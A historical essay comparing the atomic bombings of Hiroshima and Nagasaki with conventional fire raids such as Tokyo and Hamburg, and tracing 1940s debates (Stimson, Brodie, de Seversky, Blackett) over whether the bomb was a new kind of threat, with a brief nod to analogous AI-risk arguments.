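# Were nuclear weapons a new kind of threat? The 1940s and 1950s argument and its use in debates about AI

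## Bombing before and after August 1945

On 6 and 9 August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy nuclei (fission), on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Air forces had already spent years learning to destroy cities with conventional bombs. They used area bombing, which aimed to destroy whole districts of a city, in 1945 mainly by fire. Through the 1940s and 1950s scientists, officers and strategists argued over whether the new weapon was a difference in kind, meaning a change that makes old ways of defending, deciding or governing fail, or more of the same. People who disagree about the dangers of AI have since revived the argument.

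On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned out about 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, about as many as died at Hiroshima five months later. Since conventional bombers could already do this much damage in one night, it is not obvious what was new about the atomic bomb.

### From Hamburg to Tokyo

German bombers killed 538 people in the English city of Coventry in November 1940. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* compares that toll with the more than 40,000 people killed in the British and American raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943. The worst night was 27–28 July, when 787 British bombers dropped 2,326 tons of bombs, according to World War II Today.

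A firestorm made the difference. Hamburg's police president explained how it formed in a report published by the document archive GHDI as *The Police President of Hamburg Reports on the Hamburg Firestorm* (1943). High explosives tore off roofs and smashed windows, and incendiaries then lit so many fires at once that firefighters could not deal with them one by one. The hot air rose, cooler air rushed in from all sides, and the wind pulled the small fires into one large one. The area hit that night measured about 22 square kilometres (8.5 square miles). The police president called the result "novel and hitherto inconceivable in every respect", and people would soon use similar language about the atomic bomb.

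The American bombing campaign against Japan began with high-altitude attacks on factories, in which fewer than 10 percent of the bombs hit the target areas. That figure comes from the *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the US government had set up under civilian directors to study what bombing had achieved. In March 1945 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29 bombers in the Pacific, changed tactics. According to the US official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, he sent 334 aircraft loaded with incendiaries to Tokyo at night, flying at 4,900 to 9,200 feet. Tokyo's fire chief said he lost control of the situation within thirty minutes. The raid left about a million people homeless, and the attackers lost 14 aircraft.

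Estimates of the death toll vary. Japanese police recorded 83,793 deaths, and the Tokyo Fire Department estimated 97,000. Sams (2015), in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*, gives more than 100,000. Selden (2016), in *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, thinks the toll may be nearer 200,000, based on population density, wind and the authorities' motive to play the number down. This reasoning justifies more archival research, as he says, but it is not a count.

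Fire raids on other cities followed, and by the end of the war air attack had destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 Japanese cities. The monthly weight of bombs rose from 13,800 tons in March to 42,700 in July, and the Survey reports that the military planned to reach 115,000.

### The raids side by side

The Survey's companion report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, compares the two atomic attacks with the March raid on Tokyo and with the average of 93 attacks on Japanese cities.

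| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Average city raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that bombed | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| People per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |
| Area destroyed (square miles) | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Deaths, including the missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
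| Killed per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

The atomic death tolls are uncertain by a factor of nearly two. The historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein reviewed the estimates in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020) and found that they cluster around two pairs of numbers. The low pair, about 70,000 for Hiroshima and 40,000 for Nagasaki, comes from US government and military work in the 1940s. The high pair, about 140,000 and 70,000, comes from a 1977 re-estimate by Japanese and international scientists, who added groups that the first counts had missed, including commuters and Korean forced labourers. The estimates depend heavily on how many people were in each city on the morning it was bombed, which nobody knows exactly. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the two pairs. A recent history, Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025),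 gives a toll close to the high figure for Hiroshima, 119,000 civilians and 20,000 soldiers, and about 85,000 for Tokyo.

In *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, excerpted on the history site Bunk, Wellerstein points out that defenders of the atomic bombings cite the death toll in Tokyo to argue that the atomic attacks were not morally special. That argument looks stronger with the low estimates of deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki than with the high ones.

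But total deaths may be the wrong comparison, because Tokyo was a far bigger city. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein 2014) estimates that the March raid killed at most 7 percent of the residents of the districts it targeted, while the atomic bombs killed 26 to 46 percent of everyone in Hiroshima and 15 to 30 percent of everyone in Nagasaki. The last column of the table gives a cleaner comparison, because an average fire raid and the Nagasaki bomb destroyed the same area, 1.8 square miles. The bomb killed about twenty times as many people.

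Wellerstein also estimated how many people the Hiroshima bomb would have killed in Tokyo. He took a 1940 map of the city's population density, drew circles around an aiming point near the centre of the March raid, and applied the death rates that American investigators had found at each distance in Hiroshima. He got 213,000 to 344,000 dead, although the bomb would have destroyed only about a third of the area that the fires did. Moving the aiming point one kilometre, into a denser district, raised the range to 267,000–381,000. He admits that the estimate is rough, since it ignores differences in building types and time of day and assumes that fire would have spread as it did in Hiroshima. Even so, it is far enough above the March raid's actual toll to suggest that the raid and the Hiroshima bombing were much less alike than their similar death tolls imply.

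### What the bomb does

An ordinary explosive releases energy when its atoms rearrange into new molecules, whereas fission changes the atoms themselves. A neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus, hits the nucleus of a heavy atom (uranium at Hiroshima, plutonium at Nagasaki). The nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and a few more neutrons. These split further nuclei in a chain reaction that ends in about a millionth of a second. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs* reports that a pound of nitroglycerine could warm 150 pounds of water by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, while a pound of uranium could warm 2 billion pounds by the same amount.

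The energy does damage in three ways. Heat arrives first, at the speed of light. In both cities the flash lasted a fraction of a second and gave people third-degree burns up to about a mile away. It travelled in straight lines, so even a leaf could shield what was behind it.

Blast follows more slowly, as a wave of high pressure. Because both bombs exploded high in the air, the peak pressure on the ground was lower than it is right beside a 100-pound bomb. But the pressure lasted far longer, perhaps a second, so it pushed over whole buildings where an ordinary bomb would have punched a hole in a wall. At Nagasaki it damaged the structure of brick buildings out to about 6,000 feet, compared with 110 feet for a one-ton bomb.

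Nuclear radiation, in the form of gamma rays and neutrons, was the effect that earlier bombing did not have. It damages the bone marrow, so the white blood cell count falls and the victim can no longer fight infection. Some people who seemed to have escaped fell ill and died weeks later. Radiation was probably not the main cause of death in 1945, since, as *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* explains, most people close enough to receive a lethal dose were close enough for the blast or the heat to kill them first. Much of the killing resembled that of earlier bombing. Most of the fires at Hiroshima started when houses collapsed onto charcoal stoves, and they then merged into a firestorm, as at Hamburg. Nagasaki also burned, but without a firestorm.

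### Yield, and how many bombers one bomb was worth

A weapon's yield is the energy its explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tons and a megaton is 1 million tons. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* gives yields of 15 ± 3 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 ± 2 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb.

The 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb destroyed much less ground by blast than 15,000 tons of ordinary bombs could have, because of what may be called the two-thirds rule. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance, but a city is flat, so the area destroyed grows only with the square. The radius of destruction therefore grows as Y^(1/3), where Y is the yield, and the area as Y^(2/3). In an example from *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, a single 1-megaton bomb destroys 80 square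 miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs, with the same total yield, destroy 160. Applied to Hiroshima, the rule implies that about 600 evenly spaced one-ton charges would destroy as much ground by blast as the atomic bomb did (15,000^(2/3) is roughly 608). Real bombs miss and overlap, so a real raid would need more.

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its yield can reach millions of tons of TNT. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a weapon with a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb would destroy about a hundred times the area.

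The Survey estimated from wartime experience that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs, 400 tons of high explosives and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which were meant to kill people in the open. Matching those at Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of bombs. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs* gives slightly lower figures of 210 and 120 bombers. It adds that hills protected much of Nagasaki, and that the same bomb over a large, flat city would have equalled 270 bomber loads.

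These numbers recur often in later arguments, usually without the assumptions behind them. The Survey assumed the same weather and weak opposition as on the mornings of the two atomic attacks, the average bombing accuracy of the last three months of the war, and a load of about ten tons of bombs per aircraft. The Tokyo raid had averaged six tons. At six tons each, matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 350 aircraft, and an attacker would have needed even more against a country that could still defend itself.

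The Survey's estimate of physical damage seems sound enough. On that basis, the 115,000 tons a month that the Americans were planning to drop would have done as much damage as more than fifty Hiroshimas, which strongly supports the view that the bomb changed little. The estimate of casualties is less reliable. *Perdition*, an article on a little-remembered raid, reports that 327 B-29s dropped 2,120 tons of bombs on Tokyo on 13–14 April 1945, killing 2,459 people. That is almost exactly the weight the Survey thought equal to Hiroshima, but far fewer people died. The mix of bombs was different, but so was the warning. People can hear hundreds of bombers from far off and run, whereas at Hiroshima the authorities had sounded the all-clear because they saw only a few planes.

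### Seven ways for a weapon to be new

Much of the quarrel over the bomb comes from people measuring different things. At least seven are worth keeping apart.

- Total damage, or how much a country can destroy in all. The atomic bomb added little here in August 1945, since fire had already gutted most of Japan's large cities.
- Damage per aircraft. The plane over Hiroshima destroyed 4.7 square miles, about eighty times as much as each bomber over Tokyo.
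- Cost. One flight is cheap next to 279, but the attacker also has to pay for the laboratories and factories that make the bomb, and the raid figures leave those out.
- Speed. The Tokyo raid went on for nearly three hours. The flash and blast at Hiroshima took seconds.
- The chance of defence, which covers warning and shelter as well as shooting bombers down. It was not zero: some 400 people were in tunnels at Nagasaki, a few almost directly under the explosion, and the Survey found that everyone back from the entrances survived. There was room for about 100,000.
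- The number of states able to have the weapon. In 1945 only one had the atomic bomb, and only a handful could send hundreds of heavy bombers against a distant city. Whether the bomb would stay that rare was anyone's guess.
- The kind of injury. Radiation sickness was new. Burns and crushing were not, and the philosopher A. C. Grayling, whom Selden quotes, argues that the atomic bomb added "not a jot of suffering" to what the victims of Dresden and Hamburg had felt, though he allows that survivors of radiation lived with an extra dread.

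People who argue about AI return to this puzzle because their own dispute has the same form. Some say that AI models only do what people could already do with enough time, money and skill. Others reply that in 1945 someone could have cited the firebombing of Tokyo to make the same argument about the atomic bomb.

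## The case that the atomic bomb differed in kind

Most people who thought the atomic bomb differed in kind from earlier weapons did not base their case on the damage at Hiroshima. One of them went to the Pacific island of Tinian in July 1945 with the Los Alamos team, which designed the bomb, and later saw the ruins of Tokyo, Osaka, Kobe and Nagoya. In a statement published by the National Security Archive, this witness granted that no city could survive fire raids by a thousand B-29s, so wrecking a large city was nothing new. The witness still called the bomb a revolution in war.

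The case rested largely on predictions about what would happen once one aircraft could do as much damage as hundreds and other countries had the same weapon. We can now check which of those predictions came true.

### Before Hiroshima

Harry Truman knew little about the bomb when he became president after Franklin Roosevelt's death in April 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it, wrote a background paper for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves estimated that each bomb would have the power of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and that later bombs might reach 100,000 tons. He expected the bomb to win the war sooner and save American lives.

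Two days later Stimson took Truman a paper of his own, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), which hardly mentioned the war with Japan. He wrote that one bomb could destroy a city and that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process for making one. For the moment it took a huge industrial effort, but he thought it extremely probable that somebody would find easier and cheaper methods. Smaller nations "or even groups" might then make a bomb in secret and use it without warning, and a small country might conquer a very powerful one within a few days. He thought that no existing system of control would be adequate, and that a new one would require countries to accept foreign inspections of a kind nobody had ever contemplated.

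This argument depends on how many states could acquire the weapon and on the chance of defending against it, not on the bomb doing more damage than a fire raid. Size and wealth had always protected large countries, and Stimson thought they might stop doing so.

Stimson also chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on using the bomb and on what to do about it after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told its first meeting, on 9 May, to think of the bomb as "a revolutionary change in the relations in the universe", which might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up".

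Although its chairman had compared the bomb to Frankenstein's monster, the committee chose a target much as it might have for a very large conventional raid. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, summarises the notes of its meeting on 31 May, when the members discussed secrecy, the Soviet Union and the bomb's likely effect on Japan. They wanted the greatest possible psychological effect, and they agreed that the best target would be a war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by workers' houses. This looks a lot like the targets of area bombing, and the historian Barton Bernstein, whose reading Burr reports, sees in it an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

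The members' views about the future were less conventional. Gosling (1999) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, that most of them wanted to protect the American monopoly for the present but conceded that the secrets could not be kept for long. After meeting a group of industrialists on 1 June, they estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union.

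In June, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the point more forcefully in the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. They warned of an arms race, called for international control and wanted the bomb demonstrated before any attack on a city. According to Gosling, the committee's scientific advisers concluded instead that no technical test would make Japan surrender and that military use might best further the cause of peace. The two groups disagreed about what to do with the bomb, but neither treated it as an ordinary weapon.

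In his diary for May, Stimson called the bomb the "master card" in dealing with Moscow, which is how a statesman might think of any large military advantage. By 11 September he had changed his mind. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued that the bomb was "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts". If it were "merely another though more devastating military weapon", the United States could keep its secrets, stay ahead and trust to international caution to prevent the weapon's use, as it had done with poison gas. But he expected a secret and desperate arms race unless Washington approached Moscow directly, and he thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or in twenty than whether it was a willing partner by then.

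The comparison with gas is the weak point in Stimson's argument, because he does not explain why caution would prevent the use of gas but not of the bomb. No state has used an atomic weapon in war since Nagasaki, so in this respect the bomb has been more like gas than he expected.

### Brodie sets out the argument

The most careful version of the case came from Yale University. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) examined the bomb's effects on war and diplomacy. Bernard Brodie, who had written a book on naval technology, edited the volume and wrote its two chapters on war. The group circulated a draft in February 1946, and one surviving copy bears the name of General Dwight Eisenhower, then head of the US Army.

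Frederick Dunn, the director of the Yale institute behind the book, wrote an introduction describing the physicists as telling the public that the bomb was "even a different kind of difference". He was slightly wry about this, and thought they had resorted to "extramundane terms" and perhaps expected mechanical answers to a political problem. But he also called it highly misleading to speak of the bomb as just another weapon, because it had changed the basic character of war.

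Brodie wrote that everyone knew a war with atomic bombs would be worse than any before it, but that this only showed how urgent it was to make the right decisions and did not help in finding them. He wanted to know how different such a war would be, and in what ways. He gave eight propositions, the last two both numbered VII in the draft.

He first claimed that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. New York covered 365 square miles, and he thought ten bombs of the Nagasaki type would end its contribution to the national economy. Needing twenty instead would make very little difference. He concluded that an air force no bigger than those of the Second World War could destroy all the cities of a great nation in a day.

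Brodie knew the two-thirds rule, and he added that much of the extra ground a more powerful bomb destroys has no military value, so a country would do better to use its scarce material to make more bombs. He also granted that TNT and incendiaries could destroy great cities, as the condition of Europe and Japan showed.

### Two days of ordinary bombing

The concession led Brodie to what may be called the "nothing new" objection, that a technology is no special threat because existing means could already do the same harm. Officers of the US Army Air Forces had told the press that two days of routine bombing with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb. Brodie answered "Undoubtedly so", but pointed out that this would have taken at least 500 bombers, and that 500 bombers carrying atomic bombs could have destroyed 500 Hiroshimas in the same time.

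The reply does not depend on the number 500. If it takes N planeloads of ordinary bombs to match one atomic bomb, then N aircraft carrying one atomic bomb each can do N times as much damage as they could with ordinary bombs. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers with ordinary bombs could have matched the damage at Hiroshima, so the same 220 with atomic bombs could do that damage 220 times over. At the lighter loads of the Tokyo raid, the figure is 350. An officer who wanted to shrink the advantage had to show that ordinary bombing was far more efficient than the Survey estimated, and even if 50 bombers had been enough to match Hiroshima, the same 50 could have destroyed 50 cities with atomic bombs.

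The officers and Brodie were both right. The officers were comparing the damage to one city, while Brodie was comparing how much a given air force could destroy, which the bomb had multiplied by hundreds.

However, the reply depends on having 500 atomic bombs, which nobody had at the time. Brodie admitted that he was leaving tactics aside for the moment, and he assumed the bombs would be available because he expected a great power to make thousands within ten or fifteen years.

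### Why an ordinary defence would not be enough

The claim that no adequate defence existed drew more opposition from senior officers. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October 1945 that people had so far been able to devise a counter-weapon or a defence against every weapon. Brodie replied that people had got used to calling a defence an "answer" when it only reduced the damage. After the First World War the British thought they had the complete answer to the submarine, but in the Second World War slightly improved submarines sank over 23 million tons of shipping.

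Brodie's best example is London's defence against the V-1, a German pilotless flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the defenders' best day, they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and only four reached London. People considered the defence a success even though about 2,300 of the missiles hit the city in eighty days. London could absorb that many ordinary warheads, but Brodie wrote that if the four that arrived on the best day had been atomic, the survivors would not have considered the record good.

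An air force that used ordinary bombs had to send the same planes back repeatedly, and Brodie thought a campaign was worthwhile only if about 90 percent of them returned from each raid. A force that loses 10 percent each time is down to about a third of its strength after ten raids, so defenders who shot down one bomber in ten could eventually win. Against atomic bombers, the same defenders would let nine out of ten reach their targets, and the attacker would not need a second raid.

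The best single reason to call the atomic bomb different in kind is probably that it changed what counts as a successful defence. Before it, defenders could succeed by shooting down a modest share of the attackers. Against atomic bombs, even ones no bigger than those of 1945, they had to shoot down nearly every attacker.

Even here the number of bombs matters. Suppose the defenders have the same chance of stopping each attacker, independently of the others. To have an even chance of stopping all of 101 attackers, they need about a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one. At the 96 percent that London's defenders managed on their best day, at least one would almost certainly get through. But against nine attackers, 96 percent gives about a 70 percent chance of stopping them all. A country facing a handful of atomic bombs, carried by something as easy to hit as the V-1, would therefore have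 had some defence.

### Range, numbers and smuggled bombs

The bomb also increased the effective range of existing aircraft. An ordinary bomber had to carry fuel for the journey home, armour, guns and enough bombs to make the trip worthwhile. On the first B-29 raid on Japan, each plane carried thirty tons of fuel and two tons of bombs. Brodie estimated that a plane able to fly 6,000 miles nonstop had an effective bombing range well under 1,500. A single atomic bomb was enough to justify the trip, and a sufficiently callous government could sacrifice the plane and its crew and use all the fuel for a one-way flight. Japan's kamikaze attacks had already shown that governments would do this.

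In November 1945 a B-29 flew almost 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington. It carried no combat equipment, but Brodie took the flight as a rough sign of how far existing bombers could carry an atomic bomb. He concluded that distance no longer protected the United States and the Soviet Union from each other. He also expected atomic warheads to make rockets worth their cost. The German V-2, which could carry about a ton of TNT 220 miles, had probably cost more than the economic damage it did, but even a much more expensive rocket would be a cheap way to destroy a city if it carried an atomic warhead.

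General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, thought atomic bombers would still need control of the air, because each bomb was so expensive that nearly every one had to reach its target. Brodie expected the price to fall, which would leave the number of bombs as the real limit. A country that had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 hits could lose nine in ten and still succeed. He asked what would happen if 3,000 enemy bombers, each flying alone with an atomic bomb, headed for the 92 American cities with more than 100,000 people while 9,000 fighters tried to stop them. He thought few of the cities might survive. His numbers come to about 33 bombers per city, so if the fighters shot down 90 percent, around three would still reach each city.

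Brodie argued that having more bombs than the enemy would not give the old kind of security either. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000. Military planners were used to a larger army or navy nearly always being worth having, but in Brodie's account, extra bombs beyond a certain number would add very little.

Brodie was sceptical about sabotage. The chemist Harold Urey had reportedly said that an enemy could put twenty bombs in trunks, check them in at railway stations in twenty American cities and end the country's ability to defend itself. Brodie answered that the bomb was intricate and heavy, because a massive casing had to hold the explosive together long enough for the chain reaction to run. He said it would not fit in a suitcase, and he did not expect research to make it much lighter. An attacker who smuggled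 in several would also risk the police finding one and the country being warned. If small bombs did become possible, he expected the hunt for them to damage civil liberties more than anything democracies had accepted in peacetime.

### How long the monopoly would last

Stimson's fears and most of Brodie's depended on other countries getting the bomb. Brodie thought a shortage of uranium would not stop them. Uranium makes up about four to seven parts per million of the earth's crust and is roughly a thousand times as common as gold. Rich deposits were rare, but mining was such a small part of the cost of a bomb that poor ore would do. Urey thought it reasonable to assume that a determined effort could produce 10,000 bombs. Brodie concluded that bombs would stay scarce enough for an attacker to choose targets carefully, but that a country under attack would still suffer worse destruction than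 Germany had.

His last proposition was that other powers besides Britain and Canada would be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years. Groves had said publicly that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. He granted that the Soviet Union might have first-rate scientists, but thought it lacked engineers and industrial laboratories.

Brodie replied that the most important secret had disappeared on 6 August 1945, when everyone learned that the bomb worked. The Smyth Report, the official account of the project, then revealed five processes for making the explosive material, all successful as far as the Americans had pursued them. The United States had pursued all five at once, in wartime, without knowing whether any would succeed. A rival could pick one and probably spend less than half as much. By Brodie's count, the Americans had needed only two and a half years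 from the end of 1942, and he called it "ethnocentric smugness" to suppose that another great nation would need twenty or thirty.

### What armed forces would be for

If all this was right, it was hard to see what an army or navy could do. Some scientists concluded that only a world government could help. In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) instead thought the essential change was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". People who had thought it terrible that wars lasted four or five years now had to imagine wars of a few days.

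A faster attack would also kill more people for the same physical damage. A city can shelter its people when it sees a large air force coming, but not when the attack is a few planes at extreme altitude. Brodie doubted that good shelters were feasible. He was probably too pessimistic, since people deep in the tunnels at Nagasaki survived, but the tunnels didn't help anyone who had no warning.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that surprise favoured the attacker. In an article of November 1945 he called atomic bombs "weapons of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie pointed out that this view assumes, without saying so, that the attacker does not need to fear retaliation. If the victim can strike back, the attacker gains very little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. A good chance of retaliation is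 enough to deter an attack, provided that the attacker believes in it beforehand.

Oppenheimer and Brodie agreed that the bomb was a new kind of weapon but reached nearly opposite conclusions about its effects. Oppenheimer thought it rewarded aggression, while Brodie thought it could be a powerful check on aggression if governments made sure that a country under attack could always hit back. Brodie gave this task to the military, whose chief purpose until then had been to win wars, and wrote that "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

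Brodie did not think the bomb made war impossible, because modern war had already been horrible enough before 1939 to deter anyone and had not done so. He thought that one country secretly having bombs after all the others had given them up would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. Dunn had noticed the same difficulty in his introduction, where he wrote that the closer the world came to abolishing the bomb, the more a country could gain by secretly keeping a few. Both men therefore relied on the threat of atomic war to prevent it.

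### How the forecasts turned out

Some of these claims depended only on the bombs of 1945, while others depended on large stockpiles, better ways to deliver bombs, or a second country that had them.

| Claim in 1945–46 | What it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One attack could destroy all the cities of a great nation | Hundreds of bombs | The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946, 50 in 1948 and more than 5,000 by 1957 |
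| No adequate defence | More attackers than the defence could stop | No country has built a defence able to stop a large attack |
| Great powers could reach each other from home | One-way flights, or better carriers | The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental rocket in 1957 |
| Other powers would soon have the bomb | No secret that a rival could not work out or steal | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 and Britain in 1952 |
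| Small nations or groups might build one | Cheaper methods | North Korea has done so, but no group outside a government has |
| Bombs would stay too heavy to smuggle easily | No great progress in design | By the early 1960s the US Army had a warhead of about 50 pounds, with far less power than the Hiroshima bomb |
| Enormous increases in power were unlikely | No practical hydrogen bomb | The United States tested one of about 10 megatons in 1952 |

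The strongest qualification to Brodie's case is the small size of the early American stockpile. When he wrote about 500 bombers destroying 500 Hiroshimas, the United States had about nine bombs, one fewer than he had allowed for New York. Air attack had burned 66 Japanese cities by the end of the war, and the United States did not have 66 atomic bombs until about 1949. It did not have enough for the 3,000-bomb raid he imagined until about 1956. The air officers therefore had a fair point about total damage for the first few years. Brodie was right immediately about damage per aircraft, warning and defence, and his claims about whole countries became true roughly a decade later. He had said that a great power might have 5,000 bombs after ten to fifteen years of production, and the United States reached that number in about twelve.

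The forecasts about the Soviet Union look even better. Stimson had given a minimum of four years, and the first Soviet test came two weeks before the four years were up, though Groves's forecast was wrong by a generation or two. Spying partly explains the early test, since the first Soviet bomb copied the Nagasaki design from information that agents had passed on. Brodie's argument didn't rely on spying, so the test date doesn't by itself show that his reasoning was right. But he forecast that other powers would become able to make bombs in quantity between 1951 and 1956, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 200 by 1955.

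Brodie made two clear technical mistakes. He expected the bomb to stay heavy because of its casing, and he expected only limited gains in power, partly because its makers had started with such advanced technology. Neither mistake supports the view that the bomb was nothing new, since later weapons differed from ordinary explosives even more than he expected.

He was less accurate about armed forces, which he thought could have almost no useful purpose except to avert war. In June 1950 the United States went to war in Korea, and it fought for three years with infantry, ships and ordinary bombs. Nuclear weapons had not replaced conventional war, and planners who took him literally would have been unprepared for it.

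His claims about retaliation are harder to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons, as he hoped, but fear of retaliation is only one possible reason. He also said that the bomb would clearly encourage aggression if a country could use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind. The United States was in that position from 1945 to 1949, but it did not drop another bomb on anyone.

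## The case that the atomic bomb was nothing new

In the first few years after Hiroshima, several writers besides the air officers whom Brodie answered argued that the bomb had changed much less than the public believed. They had different motives. Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer, was campaigning for a bigger air force. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought the Soviet Union had sensible grounds for rejecting American proposals to control atomic energy. William Hessler, a former US naval officer, wanted his country to give up the idea of winning wars by destroying cities. All of them based their arguments on what bombing had done to Germany and Japan.

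### De Seversky among the ruins

De Seversky had flown for Russia in the First World War, and his book *Victory Through Air Power* had sold more than half a million copies. He inspected Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a consultant to the secretary of war, and then told American reporters in Tokyo that the atomic bomb was just another bomb. According to Time, he argued that two hundred B-29s with incendiaries could have done the same damage, and that much of the damage was due to flimsy construction. He said that in an American city of steel and concrete, one atomic bomb would have done no more damage than ten tons of TNT.

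De Seversky's figure of 200 bombers is close to the Strategic Bombing Survey's 220, but his figure of ten tons is too low. Hessler (1949), who was also a sceptic, wrote in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!* that the bomb would destroy or seriously damage reinforced concrete buildings within 700 or possibly 1,000 feet of the point below the explosion. A circle of that size covers about a tenth of a square mile at most, whereas Hiroshima lost 4.7 square miles, so de Seversky was right that construction matters enormously. But a one-ton bomb damaged brick buildings out to only 110 feet, which scales up to about 240 feet for a ten-ton bomb. The atomic bomb would therefore wreck at least eight times as much ground in a city of concrete as the ten-ton bomb would damage in a city of brick. American cities also had a great many brick buildings, and at Nagasaki such buildings were damaged out to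 about 6,000 feet.

By 1950 de Seversky was making a more modest version of the argument. In the foreword to *Air Power* (de Seversky 1950), the publisher grants that the bomb was by far the greatest means of devastation ever designed, but summarizes de Seversky's view as being that it was a new weapon that brought no new strategy, because an air force still had to deliver it. This view supported his case for more aircraft. He was right that the bomb still had to be delivered, but his argument leaves out how many aircraft have to get through, which is what Brodie thought had changed.

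### What 20,000 tons of TNT is worth

By the two-thirds rule, one 20-kiloton atomic bomb does as much blast damage as about 740 well-spread one-ton bombs (20,000^(2/3) is roughly 737). At the six tons that each aircraft carried to Tokyo, those bombs would fill about 123 aircraft, while 20,000 tons of bombs would fill more than 3,300. The numbers differ because the atomic bomb uses more than 96 percent of its energy on ground that a much smaller explosion would have flattened.

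The US Army knew that one large explosion does less blast damage than the same weight of explosives dispersed in small charges. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) equated the energy of an atomic bomb with that of 20,000 tons of TNT exploded in one charge, but estimated that only 800 to 900 tons in smaller, efficiently dispersed charges would do the same blast damage. The department did not say how large those charges would be. Under the simple scaling rule, matching the blast damage of a bomb with a yield of Y tons takes a total of Y^(2/3) × w^(1/3) tons of TNT in charges of w tons each. The official estimate agrees with this rule if each charge weighs roughly 1.3 to 1.8 tons.

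Nobody seems to have recorded who wrote the paper. The *Army-Navy Journal* printed it on 12 April 1947 as an expression of War Department thinking, and the military catalogue lists the author as "not known". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1947) ran a piece on the department's thinking that June, and its contents page listed no author either. Brodie (1947) wrote the companion piece on the navy's views, *Navy Department Thinking on the Atomic Bomb*, but that is no reason to think he wrote the army's.

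The next paragraph of the paper counts against using the 800 to 900 tons as proof that the bomb was ordinary. In it, the War Department wrote that the bomb was "just another bomb" in a restricted sense, but "a decision in a package" in a broader and more accurate sense. Its officials thought that military tactics had hardly changed, but that a bomber force with atomic bombs could do great damage cheaply, faster than any foreseeable defence could keep up.

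The figure of 740 tons also covers only blast and assumes perfect aim. The Survey's estimate for Hiroshima was about 2,100 tons, nearly three times as much. Anyone who uses the smaller figure to play down the bomb has to explain how 123 aircraft would place 740 bombs in an even grid.

### Blackett counts the bombs

Blackett had served in the Royal Navy, helped pioneer the scientific study of military operations in the Second World War, and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1948. That year he published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, which appeared in the United States as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*. He reasoned that the bombing of Germany was a better guide to the next war than Hiroshima and Nagasaki because it was a much larger sample.

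*Letter on Blackett's Book*, by the magazine editor Volta Torrey (*Physics Today*, April 1949), quotes the book's central passage. In it, Blackett wrote that the Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without decisive result, and that some 400 improved atomic bombs would cause the same material destruction. The number needed grows with the target country's area and population, he wrote, so a decisive result in a war between America and Russia would take thousands.

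Blackett equated 400 atomic bombs with the 1.3 million tons of bombs used in the campaign against Germany, or 3,250 tons each. For a single atomic bomb he used 2,000 tons, according to *P.M.S. Blackett*, a review by the American physicist William Fowler (1949). Both figures are well above the 740 tons given by the two-thirds rule, at which matching the campaign would have taken about 1,760 atomic bombs. Fowler still found it hard to believe that atomic bombing would not be "incredibly more effective" than the bombing of the Second World War, but he gave no calculation of his own.

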